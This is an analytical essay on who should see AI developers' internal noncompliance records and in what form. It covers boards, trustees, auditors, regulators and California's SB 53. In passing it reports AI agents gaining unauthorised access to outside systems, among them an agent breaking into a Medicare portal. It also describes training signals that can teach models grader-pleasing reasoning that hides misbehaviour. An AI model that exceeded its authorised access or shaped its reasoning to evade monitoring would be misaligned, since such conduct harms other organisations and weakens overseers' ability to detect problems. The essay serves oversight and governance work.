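# Who Sees an AI Developer's Internal Records of Noncompliance: Boards, Trustees, Auditors and Regulators

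## The records and the people who might read them

A safety framework is a document in which an AI developer sets out how it will assess and limit severe risks from its models, such as a model helping someone build a biological weapon or sabotaging the work of the people meant to supervise it. In most frameworks, the developer names the abilities that would make a model dangerous, commits to testing for them, and describes the protections it will put in place if a model has them. The developer also makes promises about procedure, such as how often it will run the tests, who approves a release, and what it will publish afterwards.

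Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, published the first such framework, the Responsible Scaling Policy (RSP), in September 2023. OpenAI and Google DeepMind followed with broadly similar documents within months, according to Anthropic (2026). In *Anthropic's RSP v3.0*, Williams and Freund of the think tank GovAI count 11 other companies that have now adopted such a framework. The frameworks began as voluntary promises, but legislators in California, New York and the European Union have since built laws on them, so a company that breaks its framework can face legal consequences as well as embarrassment. In December 2025 Anthropic published a second document, the Frontier Compliance Framework, for its statutory duties.

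A deviation is a departure from a requirement of the framework, whether or not it caused harm. A noncompliance record is any internal record of a suspected or confirmed deviation, such as a staff report, an investigation file, or an exception that a manager approved. Companies publish their frameworks but mostly keep these records to themselves. Directors, trustees, auditors and regulators all have some claim to see them, but it is far from settled which of them should, and whether they should get the records themselves or someone else's account of them.

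### How a record comes into being

First, someone has to notice the noncompliance, as when an engineer sees that a test ran late or a reviewer compares what the company did with what it had promised. This is probably the least dependable step. From May 2025 to April 2026, Anthropic's biological classifiers (programs that block a model from helping with biological weapons) did not run on any traffic through the platforms where outside contractors converse with its models and rate their answers. The Next Web's *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off* (2026) reports that roughly 50,000 people had this access and generated about 133 million exchanges. A software flag meant for internal use had switched off both the blocking and the logging, so finding the affected traffic later required going back to the raw transcripts. A director who had asked during those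 months to see every noncompliance record in the company would not have learned about the problem.

Next, someone has to report the problem or log it. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), staff may report potential noncompliance anonymously or under their own names. They can report to at least two recipients: the Responsible Scaling Officer (RSO), who is in charge of implementing the policy, and an executive who does not report to the RSO. Anonymous reports go through NAVEX, a commercial reporting tool, according to AIWI, an organisation that supports whistleblowers in AI. Since early 2026, employees have also been able to ask informally whether something might be a violation, according to Anthropic's log of policy changes (Anthropic, 2026). The informal route makes it easier to speak up, but an employee who asks and hears that all is well may leave no record.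 A problem that someone raises in a chat channel and a colleague fixes the same afternoon may also go unrecorded.

Next comes triage, in which someone decides whether the matter falls under the framework, how urgent it is and who should look into it. This takes judgement. For example, Anthropic promises to publish a risk analysis when it "publicly" deploys a model that it determines is significantly more capable than those it has already analysed. If early access for a few dozen partner companies doesn't count as public, then giving that access without publishing an analysis is not a deviation, and there may be no file. Interpreting the policy is one of the RSO's listed duties.

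An investigator then works out what happened, when it began, whether it is still going on and how much risk it created. The investigator also needs the right version of the rules. The July 2026 RSP is the ninth version since 2023, and conduct that broke one version may be allowed under the next. The company then makes a correction and closes the case. Anthropic commits to documenting both the report and its findings. With an approved exception, by contrast, a manager permits the deviation in advance, and the record exists before it happens.

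### The four shortfalls of 2024

In October 2024, when Anthropic replaced the first version of its policy, it published a list of ways it had fallen short of "the full letter" of the requirements over the year. Anthropic has since completely rewritten the policy again, so the list is now a historical record. It is still a useful example of what deviations look like because the items are specific and rather mundane.

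Anthropic had finished its most recent round of evaluations three days after the three-month interval ran out. It said that its teams had used the time to get better at drawing out what the models could do, and that this had improved the tests. The new policy clarified how to measure the interval and lengthened it to six months.

Another item concerned the test for autonomy, a model's ability to carry out long tasks by itself. Anthropic replaced the policy's placeholder tasks with others that it thought better measured the same benchmark (tasks that take an expert two to eight hours). On one reading of an ambiguous passage, Anthropic should also have amended the policy, but it had not. The new version of the policy removed the ambiguity.

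Some evaluations had also lacked basic elicitation techniques, which get a model to show its full ability. Anthropic named best-of-N, where testers sample several answers and keep the best, and chain-of-thought prompting, where the model reasons step by step before it answers. Anthropic had noted the gaps in an internal report. It judged the risk of a serious underestimate to be low and began to track such gaps systematically.

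The last shortfall involved a safety margin. The first policy called for tests that would detect when a model was still about a sixfold scale-up away from dangerous ability. In one domain, Anthropic had not designed its evaluations to establish that margin. It said that its current techniques could not confidently make such predictions, relied on observation and rough forecasts instead, and noted this in the new policy.

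Anthropic judged that all four posed minimal risk. It concluded that its policies needed more flexibility and that it needed a better process for tracking its own compliance.

Of the four, the three-day delay is the easiest to detect and count, but it probably mattered least. The missing elicitation techniques could have made the results wrong, because a model that fails a test without step-by-step reasoning might pass with it, and a determined user would certainly try it. Outsiders can do little to check the "low" risk rating Anthropic gave this, because the report with the details was internal.

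In three of the four cases, the company's correction included a change to the text of the policy. That can be sensible, since a deadline that pushes people into hasty testing is a bad deadline, and a requirement that the company's testers have no means of meeting does little good. But a company could also remove an inconvenient rule this way, and the two kinds of change would look much alike in a list of closed cases. To tell them apart, a reader would want to know who proposed the change, when, and whether anyone objected, and the published list includes none of this.

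### Deviations and incidents

An incident is an event that did harm or came close to it. Incidents overlap with deviations, and people often confuse the two, but many deviations harm no one and some incidents break no rule.

A regulator who hears only about harm would have no reason to hear about the late evaluations of 2024 or the eleven months without classifiers. The late evaluations hurt nobody. The missing classifiers were a far more serious lapse, but as far as Anthropic can tell, they hurt nobody either. When the company found the gap, it ran one of its own models over every message the contractors had sent. The model flagged 1,197 transcripts as high risk. Of these, 757 came from Anthropic's own teams, and all but 62 of the rest came from deliberate attempts to test the safeguards. Staff read those 62, plus 30 of the deliberate tests chosen at random, and found no clearly concerning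 misuse. Yet for at least the last two months of that period, the RSP had committed Anthropic to maintain a set of protections that included classifier guards, so on a plain reading this was a deviation. The company also revised its view of the risk its models had posed in February 2026 from very low to low. The Next Web quotes the company as admitting that the discovery suggests "an increased likelihood of other, similar issues unknown to us".

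A developer could also keep every promise in a policy like the RSP and still have a serious incident. On July 30, 2026, Anthropic disclosed three incidents in which Claude models gained unauthorised access to other organisations' real systems during cybersecurity evaluations. It later found a fourth. These incidents were more serious than paperwork failures, but it is hard to identify an RSP requirement that they broke. The policy's capability thresholds cover chemical and biological weapons, misaligned AI in high-stakes settings and automated research, but not cyberattacks.

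Incident-reporting laws therefore cover only some noncompliance. California's SB 53, the state's 2025 law on frontier AI, requires developers to report four kinds of "critical safety incident" to the state, and a skipped or late evaluation is not one of them.

Many failures are hard to place in either of the two categories. Anthropic now publishes a Risk Report every three to six months, and the August 2026 report has a section on "safety process failures". *Anthropic Risk Report* (2026), by the blogger thezvi, quotes that section at length. In one case, the private reasoning that a model writes before answering had leaked into the calculation of its training rewards. This can teach a model to write reasoning that pleases the grader, which makes the reasoning less useful for catching misbehaviour. The leak affected an estimated 5.1% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. In another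 case, filters meant to keep certain transcripts out of the training data had failed unnoticed for several generations of models. No outsider was harmed, and it is debatable whether either failure broke a requirement of the framework. This matters because a company that records such a failure as an engineering bug may never send it to the people who read noncompliance records.

### The readers

Managers can correct a deviation faster than anyone outside the company can. They can rerun the test, switch the classifiers back on or rewrite the rule. When Anthropic learned in April 2026 that a few contractors had used a flaw to get access to models outside their assigned work, it contained the problem within 90 minutes.

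Directors rarely fix problems themselves, but they can question managers, refuse to approve a plan and, ultimately, dismiss the chief executive. Anthropic promises its board quarterly updates on reports of noncompliance, and SB 53 requires the largest developers to share reports from staff with officers and directors at least once a quarter. The trustees of Anthropic's Long-Term Benefit Trust (LTBT), who have no financial stake in the company, can elect members of its board, which gives them indirect power over management.

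Auditors examine evidence and either attest to a conclusion or decline to. Anthropic commits to commissioning a procedural compliance review roughly once a year, in which a third party checks whether the company followed its main procedures, not whether its models are safe. METR's *Review of “Risks from automated R&D” section in the Anthropic Risk Report* shows more clearly how an outsider can use inside knowledge. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, read non-public material and then announced that Anthropic had not adequately supported its conclusion that the risk was very low. METR could not order the company to do anything, but it could publicly withhold its endorsement, which does a company some harm.

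Regulators such as the European Commission's AI Office can demand documents and impose penalties. Legislators can mostly just ask questions. After the July disclosures, the office of US Rep. Casar asked what period, models and types of evaluation Anthropic's search of 141,006 test runs had covered, and whether the company could affirm that the three incidents were the only ones. The three were not the only ones. The search had missed a set of transcripts, which Anthropic found in August while assembling material to share with METR.

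### What they might read, and who writes it

Any of these readers might receive a raw log, a case summary or a trend report. A raw log contains the individual entries as first recorded, with dates, sources and later edits. A case summary is an account of one or more deviations by someone who has selected and interpreted the entries. A trend report gives counts, rates or ages of deviations over time, without describing individual cases.

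For the three-day delay of 2024, a raw log might contain the original deadline, a message from the testing team asking for more time, a reply, and the date on which someone first called the delay a breach. The case summary is the short paragraph that Anthropic published. A trend report would show the delay only as one late evaluation, next to the numbers for earlier quarters.

Someone inside the company has to produce all three, and that person often has a stake in what they contain. Anthropic's RSO oversees and interprets the policy, approves relevant decisions to develop or deploy models, and receives reports of violations. An employee who thinks a model was released before the required tests were complete may be complaining about a decision the RSO approved. Anthropic partly addresses this conflict by requiring that reports about the RSO's own conduct go to at least one board member as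 well as the alternative recipient. That requirement doesn't cover cases where nobody accuses the RSO of anything and the question is only whether a lapse was "material" or worth a paragraph.

Williams and Freund write that Anthropic will be "grading its own homework" until there is more outside review. They were referring to the company's Risk Reports and public goals, but the point applies at least as well to its records of its own lapses.

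Insiders have an advantage in reading these records because they know the systems, while an outsider with a thousand log entries might not see which ones matter. Insiders also don't always choose the flattering version. Much of what the public knows about Anthropic's failures in 2026 comes from Anthropic. Before publishing its August Risk Report, the company had its own model review it, with access to internal documents and chat channels. The model's review criticised one section as "more reassuring than the full record supports" and objected that the company had fully redacted an incident it could have described in general terms. Anthropic published the report despite these criticisms, which it printed and called fair.

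Anthropic also described the failures in that report as a "representative sample". thezvi, who thought the disclosures did the company credit, considered the news modestly good if the sample is representative and covers a large share of the serious problems, but bad if it is a small part of a much larger set or omits the worst cases. Only the people who chose the sample can tell how much of the full set it covers and whether the worst cases are in it.

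## What raw logs, summaries and trends each reveal

Several people handle a developer's records before a director or regulator reads them, and some information is lost each time. Developers don't publish their raw logs, so the example below is an invented one.

### Illustration: one quarter in three forms

Suppose that the log of an imaginary developer has eight entries for January to March.

| Logged | Who reported it | What the entry describes | Later edits | Closed |
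|---|---|---|---|---|
| January 6 | Testing team | A biological evaluation is a day late | None | January 9 |
| January 14 | Anonymous employee | A safety classifier is off on an internal tool | Triage team relabels it a known bug | January 15 |
| January 22 | Internal reviewer | A manager approved a release before the safety review was complete | The same manager lowers the severity from high to low | February 5 |
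| February 3 | Engineer on another team | The classifier is off on the internal tool | Triage team marks it a duplicate | February 4 |
| February 10 | Tester | An evaluation left out a standard elicitation technique | None | February 20 |
| February 17 | Automated scan | A former employee still has access to a model | None | February 18 |
| March 2 | Outside contractor | The classifier is off on the internal tool | Triage team sets the severity to high | March 6, after a repair |
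| March 10 | Manager | An approved exception lets a minor update skip one test | None | Still open |

Three entries concern the same classifier, so there are six deviations. Anyone with the log can see that an employee reported the missing classifier on January 14, that the triage team closed the report the next day, and that the repair came 51 days after the first warning. The log also shows that the manager who approved the release too early later lowered the severity of the complaint about it.

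The compliance team then writes case summaries for the board. It merges the three classifier entries and keeps the latest, which has the fullest account: "In March a contractor reported that a classifier was off on one internal tool. Engineers restored it within four days." This is accurate, but it omits the two earlier reports and the seven weeks of inaction, so the board sees only a quick repair. The summary of the early release gives the final severity but omits the original one and who changed it.

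The trend report is even shorter. It lists six deviations, the same number as last quarter. One was of high severity, and five were closed, in a median of four days. That median depends on how the compliance team merged the entries. If the classifier case is counted from the first report, the median rises to ten days and the longest case goes from 14 days to 51. The trend report also omits that it took an outsider to get the most serious problem fixed.

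A more careful trend report could count days from the first report, break the cases down by who found them, and show how often someone lowered a severity rating. These improvements would take little effort, but someone has to choose the measures in advance, and they may all miss the next quarter's problem.

On June 18, 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into a statistics portal belonging to Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. OpenAI says it discovered the break-in 54 days later, and about 30 more days passed before it told the government (Stone, 2026, *When AI Agents Break In, Governments Shouldn't Be Stuck With the Cleanup*). The incident may not have been a deviation from OpenAI's framework, but a deviation with the same history would appear in a quarterly count only as a 1, without the dates that show these delays.

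Raw entries can also be wrong or incomplete, and a good summary can correct them. *Quality review of an adverse incident reporting system* examined surgical reports at Ninewells Hospital in Scotland from 2004 to 2009. It found that staff had put 81 of 3,142 incidents in the most serious category, but 19 of the 81 did not meet the hospital's criteria for that category and 31 lacked vital information. A director who read only those entries would have overestimated the number of serious incidents and missed important facts about others. An investigator can fill such gaps by calling the people involved. The manager in the invented log may likewise have been right to lower the severity.

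Selected cases show how things go wrong, but they are a poor guide to how often. *The Agent Incident Registry* (2026), a collection of 336 public records of AI agent failures, warns that much of the apparent pattern in its outcomes reflects the type of disclosure each case came from. A trend report is at least meant to count everything, and it can reveal a pattern that individual cases hide. If the biological evaluation is a few days late every quarter, each delay may have a decent excuse, and only the series shows that the deadline isn't working.

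More incidents are lost when records leave the organisation. *Hospitals reported few captured patient harm events to CMS and States*, by the inspector general of the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS OIG), looked at 94 cases of patient harm that hospitals had recorded in their own systems. Federal or state rules required the hospitals to report 15 of these to the authorities, but they reported five.

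### Illustration: a doubling that the count misses

Suppose the developer averages six deviations a quarter, and a director who sees only the totals wants to know when things have got worse. Some quarters will have four deviations and some nine, purely by chance. If deviations happen independently and at a steady rate, the counts follow a Poisson distribution. With an average of m deviations a quarter, the chance of exactly k in a given quarter is m^k × e^(−m) / k!.

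With an average of six deviations a quarter, these chances add up to about a 4% probability of 11 or more, which would happen roughly once in six years. An alarm set at 11 would therefore give few false alarms, but it could miss a real increase. If the true rate doubled to 12, about 35% of quarters would still have ten or fewer deviations, and the director would see nothing unusual in them. Setting the alarm at ten would cut the misses to 24% but double the false alarms to 8%.

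The director could also pool two quarters. The normal total is then 12, the doubled total is 24, and setting the alarm at 19 keeps the false alarm rate about the same.

| Alarm rule | Chance of a false alarm at the normal rate | Chance of missing a doubled rate |
|---|---|---|
| 11 or more in one quarter | 4.3% | 34.7% |
| 11 or more in at least one of two quarters | 8.3% | 12.1% |
| 19 or more in two quarters together | 3.7% | 12.8% |

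Pooling the two quarters cuts the misses from 35% to 13%. Much of that gain comes from waiting, since a director who checks each quarter separately catches the change about as often. But pooling produces less than half as many false alarms as separate checks. The drawback is that a doubling in January may not raise an alarm until the end of June, which is a long time at a company that releases several models a year.

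Real conditions are probably less favourable than this. Deviations cluster, as when one understaffed team misses three deadlines in a month, and this makes large swings more common. The director also has to know what is normal, which is harder when a developer keeps rewriting its framework and so changes what counts as a deviation. A company that runs twice as many evaluations will also probably have twice as many late ones. *Deviant Machines* (2026) calls for incident-reporting rules under which developers would count the cases they contained as well as the failures. Trend reports on deviations could similarly give the number of tests that ran on time.

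Counts this small are realistic. NAVEX's *2026 Whistleblowing & Incident Management Benchmark Executive Summary and Regional Data Highlights* (2026) gives a median of 1.65 internal reports per 100 employees for 2025. At that rate, a company with 2,000 staff would get about eight reports a quarter on all subjects, and only some would concern its safety framework.

The standard way to tell a real change from chance variation is a control chart, which plots a count over time along with the range that chance alone would produce. Boards seldom get one. *Retrospective evaluation of an intervention based on training sessions* cites a study of board papers from 30 English hospitals, in which only 72 of 589 charts were control charts and 14 hospitals had none. Without control charts, boards can overreact as well as miss real changes. In *Understanding corporate governance of healthcare quality*, a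 study of eight Australian public hospitals, an interviewee complained that a red flag on a dashboard could horrify the board when it reflected only chance variation.

Directors can also be too confident in their own organization's performance. Duckett's *What information should a hospital board receive about hospital quality?* describes a 2012 survey in which nearly every hospital board member in Victoria, Australia, rated their own service's care as at least as good as the typical service's. Duckett concluded that management was not giving boards adequate information, and proposed about 70 more indicators, some shown on control charts.

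### Illustration: twice the deviations or twice the candour

Even a change too big to be chance is hard to interpret, because the number of reports equals the number of deviations multiplied by the share that people report. Suppose the developer has 12 deviations in a quarter and staff report half of them, which gives six reports. If there are 12 reports the next quarter, deviations may have doubled to 24 with staff still reporting half, or there may have been 12 again with staff reporting all of them. The trend would be the same whether compliance had become much worse or reporting had improved.

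The raw log can help explain a rise in reports. If most of the new entries are minor and come from people who had never reported anything before, it's more likely that people are reporting more openly. If the new entries are serious and come from the same few people as usual, compliance has probably got worse.

Records can grow because people record more, as happened in American hospitals. HHS OIG has twice checked whether hospitals had recorded harm events that its own reviewers found. In a 2012 report, hospitals had missed 86% of them. By 2025 the figure was 49%, according to Becker's Hospital Review's *Hospitals miss 49% of patient harm events*. Advisory Board's *Hospitals overlook almost half of patient harm events* (2025) adds that the status of another 16% was unclear, so the share recorded rose from 14% to between 35% and 51%. The rate of harm hardly changed, at about a quarter of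 hospitalised Medicare patients in both periods. If the two studies are comparable, hospitals' records of harm would have grown to between 2.5 and 3.6 times their former size without patients being any worse off. According to HHS OIG's *Hospitals Did Not Capture Half of Patient Harm Events*, staff in many of the missed cases had not thought of the event as harm, often because the hospital defined harm narrowly. An AI developer that defines deviations narrowly will likewise have a short log.

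England's national reporting system grew even faster. It received 66,931 reports for 2003 to 2005 and more than a million a year by 2013. In *Can Patient Safety Incident Reports Be Used to Compare Hospital Safety?*, Howell, Burns and colleagues (2015) analysed 5.9 million of these reports and found no significant link between a hospital's reporting rate and its mortality or patient satisfaction. They advised against judging hospitals' safety by their reporting rates, which regulators were doing at the time.

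The best evidence on companies comes from Stephen Stubben of the University of Utah and Kyle Welch of George Washington University. NAVEX, which runs the reporting tool that Anthropic uses, gave them anonymised access to its customers' records. *Throw out your assumptions about whistleblowing* (Welch and Stubben, 2020) puts the total at more than two million internal reports, on matters such as harassment, theft, workplace safety and accounting, from over 1,000 listed US companies. *Internal Whistleblowing’s Counterintuitive Impact on Lawsuits and Settlements* (CLS Blue Sky Blog, 2018) summarises their first analysis, which covered more than 900 companies' systems. They had no names or text, so they measured how actively each company used its system, partly by the number of reports, and compared this with its later legal troubles.

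Companies with more active systems had fewer lawsuits. A one-standard-deviation increase in activity (roughly the gap between an average company and one in the top sixth) went with 3.9% fewer pending lawsuits and 8.9% lower total settlements in the following year. Over three years, the differences were 6.9% and 20.4%. The study found no evidence that active systems led to more complaints to regulators.

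This does not establish that reports prevent lawsuits. The companies with active systems were also more profitable, and those with weak governance used their systems less. Good managers might both encourage staff to speak up and keep the company out of court. Stubben and Welch point out that companies with worse problems should have more reports and more lawsuits, which would bias the result the other way. That makes the result more striking, but good management could still explain it. The study does undermine the assumption that a high count of reports means a badly run company. A director who makes that assumption also gives managers a reason to record less.

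A very low count also deserves suspicion. The US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC) tells inspectors in *Problem Identification and Resolution* (2026) that a department that identifies few of its own problems may have too high a threshold for what counts as a problem.

### Illustration: estimating what nobody reported

Raw logs, summaries and trends cannot include deviations that nobody noticed, but a second, independent search makes it possible to estimate their number with a method biologists developed for counting wild animals.

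Suppose staff report 12 deviations in a quarter. A separate team then reviews the same quarter from scratch, comparing the framework's requirements with the test records, and finds ten deviations, including four that staff reported. The team therefore found a third of the deviations that staff reported. If it also found a third of all deviations, the total is three times ten, or 30. Staff and the team found 18 different deviations between them, which leaves about 12 that neither found.

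The estimate is very rough because the numbers are so small. It would have been 40 with three matches instead of four, and 24 with five.

The estimate also assumes that the two sources are independent, so that the check is equally likely to find a deviation whether or not staff reported it. This is doubtful at an AI developer, because staff and checkers will both spot a missed deadline easily and struggle to spot a generous interpretation of an ambiguous rule. The overlap is then too large and the estimate too low, so the true total would probably be more than 30. If the checkers skipped whatever staff had already reported, the estimate would be too high. *Estimating the number of homeless deaths in France, 2008–2010* lists three further conditions: that the researchers can match cases correctly, that every case has the same chance of appearing in a given source, and that the population doesn't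 change in the meantime.

Two sources are not enough to tell whether they are independent of each other, which is why *Performance of French medico-administrative databases in epidemiology of infectious diseases* recommends using at least three. *Accuracy of fatal occupational injury registration in a high-income country* gives an example from Norway of sources that may not be independent. The police and the labour inspectorate hear about a death at work, and the doctor who fills in the death certificate has probably heard from them.

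Matching requires individual entries. A reader with only the two totals, 12 and 10, doesn't know how many entries overlap. The estimate would be 12 if ten did and 120 if only one did. Case summaries would be enough only if they covered every case and listed each deviation separately.

*Sensitivity of routine system for reporting patient safety incidents* (Sari, Sheldon and Cracknell, 2007) compared individual staff incident reports with patients' case notes for 1,006 admissions to an English hospital. The case notes revealed 270 incidents that staff had not reported, staff had reported 21 that reviewers did not find in the notes, and 33 appeared in both sources. Staff reports therefore covered 54 of the 324 known incidents. Multiplying the two sources' totals and dividing by the number of shared incidents (303 × 54 / 33) gives an estimate of about 496 incidents in all. The reporting system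 did worst on the most important cases, picking up six of the 110 admissions that involved actual harm.

Outsiders have already provided a second source of evidence about what AI agents did. According to *Deviant Machines*, a dataset from the research organisation Transluce moved the earliest known activity in the 2026 agent incidents from May back to March, and possibly to November 2025. Two months after OpenAI disclosed that its agents had accidentally hacked Hugging Face, a site where developers share AI models, the company was still trying to work out everything they had done (Seetharaman, Satter and Horwitz, 2026, *Exclusive-OpenAI works to understand full scope of agent activity*). Discussing the incident that Anthropic's own search missed, *From Reactive Containment to Proactive Assurance* (2026) concludes that a search that finds nothing is weak evidence unless the company can show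 that its transcripts are complete and that the search would have caught a problem.

### The case against raw logs

Raw log entries hold much that summaries and trends lose, but there are four serious objections to giving every reader the log.

One problem with raw logs is their volume, but it is easy to exaggerate, because a log of deviations is far smaller than the activity records behind it. *Investigation into AI hacks costs OpenAI over half a million dollars* (Kitson, 2026) reports that OpenAI was searching 50 petabytes of data for unintended actions by its agents, at more than $500,000 a day. No director will read that much data, but a director could read the eight entries above in two minutes. If a log has thousands of entries, a reader can take a sample, provided that the reader and not the company picks it. At nuclear plants, NRC inspectors review trends twice a year and study at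 least seven selected issues in depth each year, and the NRC sends in a team every three years. Under an earlier edition of the procedure, inspectors based at the plant screened every item before choosing which to follow up. The current trend review also looks for signs that a plant has come to accept a long-standing fault, including changes to the plant's own acceptance criteria. A reader of an AI developer's log could likewise look for deviations that the company resolved by rewriting the rule.

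Readers may also lack the expertise to tell a harmless entry from a dangerous one. A trustee who doesn't know what an elicitation technique is could easily worry about the late test and pass over the flawed one. The company can help by attaching its explanation to the entry, and a board can hire someone who understands the tests. Experts also make mistakes in choosing what to include. A busy summary writer would leave out second-hand reports and reports with few details, yet Welch and Stubben found that these were especially useful for avoiding lawsuits and fines. Compliance officers told them that people who file sparse reports often want to see who comes to talk to them before saying more.

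The objection that I would expect employees to care about most concerns the people who made the reports.

In Welch and Stubben's data, 71.5% of reporters gave their names, and in a small team a date and a subject can be enough to identify one who didn't. Howell and colleagues found that reporting rates in English hospitals were somewhat higher where staff said that reports stayed confidential and lower where staff said that the hospital punished people involved in incidents, though both correlations were weak. Redaction can remove much of the risk of identification. In the invented log, the phrase "engineer on another team" protects the engineer fairly well and still shows that the warning came from outside the team responsible. NRC inspectors may use records of employees' concerns, but may discuss them only with plant staff who already have access and with colleagues who need to know.

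Finally, an entry about an unrepaired flaw could help an attacker. *What Should Frontier AI Developers Disclose About Internal Deployments?* (2026) acknowledges that some disclosures carry risks to security, intellectual property and public relations, and suggests giving the details privately to regulators or trusted evaluators. *Risk Reporting for Developers' Internal AI Model Use* (2026) recommends that reports to regulators be as complete as reasonably possible, with redactions where necessary and a separate confidential annex on insider threats. Redacting the details of a flaw for security is reasonable. But a reader can't tell from a redacted paragraph whether the developer was protecting security or avoiding embarrassment, which is a poor reason to keep something from a director or a regulator.

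A right to request any entry would help with that. The company could routinely send summaries and trends, along with a numbered list giving each entry's date, subject, source, severity and status, and the reader could request the full text of any that looked odd. In the invented quarter, the list would have shown three entries about one classifier, the first from January. The list has to include entries that the company merged, relabelled or closed as bugs, because a reader can't request an entry without knowing it exists.

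## What the law requires directors to be told

In the United States, the laws of California and Delaware largely determine what an AI developer's directors must be told about deviations. California's SB 53 requires the largest developers to send certain staff reports to their directors every quarter. Delaware company law, which applies to Anthropic and OpenAI because both are incorporated there, is much vaguer. It requires directors to make a good-faith effort to set up a system that keeps them informed. Neither law requires a company to send its directors a raw log, but California's comes closer to that than some law firms have told their clients.

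### California's anonymous channel

Section 1107.1(e) of California's Labor Code, added by *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025), requires a large frontier developer to provide a "reasonable internal process" through which covered employees can report concerns anonymously.

A covered employee is one whose job includes assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. It's unclear how many people that is. The Institute for Law & AI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* notes that these incidents include unauthorised access to a model's weights (the numbers that training produces) if it leads to a loss of property. A broad reading would therefore cover anyone who works on information security, while a narrow one would cover only the safety team, or just the part of it that deals with catastrophic risks. The Institute expects most staff whose work relates to AI safety to qualify,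 but a court may have to decide.

These employees can report that the developer's activities pose a "specific and substantial danger" to the public from a catastrophic risk. The risk must be of a single incident that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people or destroy over $1 billion of property, and only certain causes count, such as a model helping to make a biological weapon or escaping its developer's control. Employees can also report that the developer has violated SB 53's rules on transparency and safety frameworks. Most deviations will fall only into this second category.

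An employee needs only a good-faith belief to use the channel, but protection from retaliation requires "reasonable cause to believe", a higher standard. The Institute notes that an employee who reports honestly but on weak evidence may have no claim under section 1107.1 if the company identifies and punishes them. The section does not explicitly forbid a company from trying to find out who wrote an anonymous report.

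The company must give the employee who made the report a monthly update on its investigation and on what it has done in response. At least once a quarter, it must share "the disclosures and responses" with its officers and directors. If the employee has accused an officer or director of wrongdoing, the company doesn't have to share the report with that person, but it must still share it with the others.

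This exception is narrower than the one in the California Legislature's *SB 1047*, an earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024. That bill would not have required a company to share a report with any officer or director whose "acts or omissions" the report implicated, whether or not the employee had accused them. Suppose an employee reports that the company released a model before finishing its tests, but doesn't know which officer approved the release. SB 53 requires the company to show that officer the report, which SB 1047 would not have done. Even when the employee accuses a particular officer or director, SB 53 still allows the company to show that person the report.

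### When a deviation breaks the law

Normally, a company that breaks its own policy has not thereby broken the law. SB 53 changes this for large developers, which must "write, implement, comply with" and publish a framework for managing catastrophic risks. The penalty clause confirms it by listing failure to comply with one's own framework among the violations that can cost up to $1 million each. (The official digest at the front of the Act omits "comply with", so a reader who stopped there could miss this.)

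The Act sets no minimum size for a breach, although the penalty depends on severity. If it had been in force in 2024, the three-day delay in finishing the Anthropic evaluations could have counted as a violation, and a covered employee could have reported it through the channel. The Act also prohibits materially false or misleading statements about compliance with the framework, so an employee could report those too.

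Developers still have considerable control over what counts as a breach, because they write the framework and can change it as long as they publish any material change and a justification within 30 days. They may also have more than one document, so a deviation from Anthropic's RSP might not violate the Act if the company's Frontier Compliance Framework has no matching requirement. But the Act defines a framework broadly enough that a lawyer could argue the RSP counts as well.

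The channel is for reports that the developer "violated" the Act, in the past tense. An employee's report that the company plans to skip a test next week doesn't quite fit that wording, unless the plan also poses a catastrophic danger, though a sensible company would accept the report anyway.

SB 53 doesn't name the large developers or require the state to list them. A developer qualifies if it has trained, or begun to train, a model with more than 10^26 computing operations and had revenue above $500 million in the previous calendar year. In January 2026 the Institute for Law & AI counted only OpenAI as large, and placed xAI over the computing threshold but not the revenue one. That list was probably too short. The revenue test includes the revenue of companies under common control, and Elon Musk controls SpaceX as well as xAI. Anthropic evidently considers itself a large developer, since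 it wrote a framework for its duties under the Act, which requires one only from large developers. Google easily meets the revenue test, and its latest models probably exceed the computing threshold.

### Disclosures or summaries

Section 1107.1(e) requires a company to share disclosures and responses with its officers and directors each quarter. Tech Policy Press describes the duty accurately, but two law firms word it differently. Greenberg Traurig's *California Expands Whistleblower Retaliation Protections for Employees in the AI Sector* describes what officers and directors must receive as "summaries of disclosures and responses", but the word "summaries" doesn't appear in the section. Kilpatrick Townsend (2025) refers to "quarterly briefings to officers or directors", which would let a company brief its officers and skip the board, although the statute requires it to inform both.

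The rest of the Act makes it hard to read "summaries" into this rule. The California Legislature used the word where it wanted summaries, as in the duty to send the state a summary of any assessment of catastrophic risk from internal use, and asked for "anonymized and aggregated information" where it wanted statistics. SB 1047 also distinguished a complaint from a summary of it, since it would have let the Attorney General release a complaint "or a summary of that complaint". SB 53 also directs courts to construe it liberally to achieve its purposes, which include transparency.

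"The disclosures" most naturally means the reports themselves, but a company could argue that summaries are enough. The Act doesn't define "shared", so giving a director an accurate account of a report arguably counts as sharing it. SB 1047 required sharing of "each disclosure and response", and SB 53 dropped the word "each", perhaps to allow some grouping. A paraphrase can also protect an anonymous employee whose writing style is recognisable, although a company can instead redact identifying details and pass on the rest. Until a court settles the question, a cautious company would send directors the reports with a summary on top.

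The meaning of "response" is less clear. It most obviously covers what the company tells the employee and does about the problem. It also seems to include the employee's own replies, because the exception for accused officers covers wrongdoing that an employee alleges "in a disclosure or response". If so, directors should see any objection the employee made to how the company closed the case.

Giving directors the reports themselves instead of a summary would have made a large difference in the invented quarter described earlier. Suppose the anonymous employee who reported the missing classifier on January 14 was a covered employee and used this channel. By mid-February the company would have had to tell the employee that it had closed the report as a known bug, and the employee could have objected or gone to the Attorney General. By the end of March the directors would have received the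 original report and the company's response, and could have seen that the first warning came seven weeks before the repair, a fact the compliance team's summary left out.

### What the channel misses

Even so, the directors would have been entitled to see only one of the eight entries in that log. The other seven came from a contractor, an automated scan, or staff who used ordinary channels. If nobody uses the anonymous channel, directors are entitled to nothing under section 1107.1(e), and they can't tell whether the company had no deviations or nobody reported them.

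Contractors have no statutory right to use the channel, though SB 1047 would have given them one. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53* (2025), legislators removed contractors from SB 53's whistleblower protections to address opponents' concerns, and also dropped a requirement for independent audits from 2030. Excluding contractors is a serious gap because developers often hire them to test their models' safety. Contractors were the people using Anthropic's models during the eleven months without biological classifiers, and SB 53 would have given them no route to the board if they had noticed a model answering questions it should have refused.

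California's general whistleblower law protects any employee, including those outside the covered group, who reports a violation of law to someone in the company with authority to investigate it. A breach of the framework now counts as such a violation. But SB 53 doesn't clearly require the company to let employees outside the covered group use the anonymous channel. If they report in some other way, the company has no duty under this section to pass the report to its directors.

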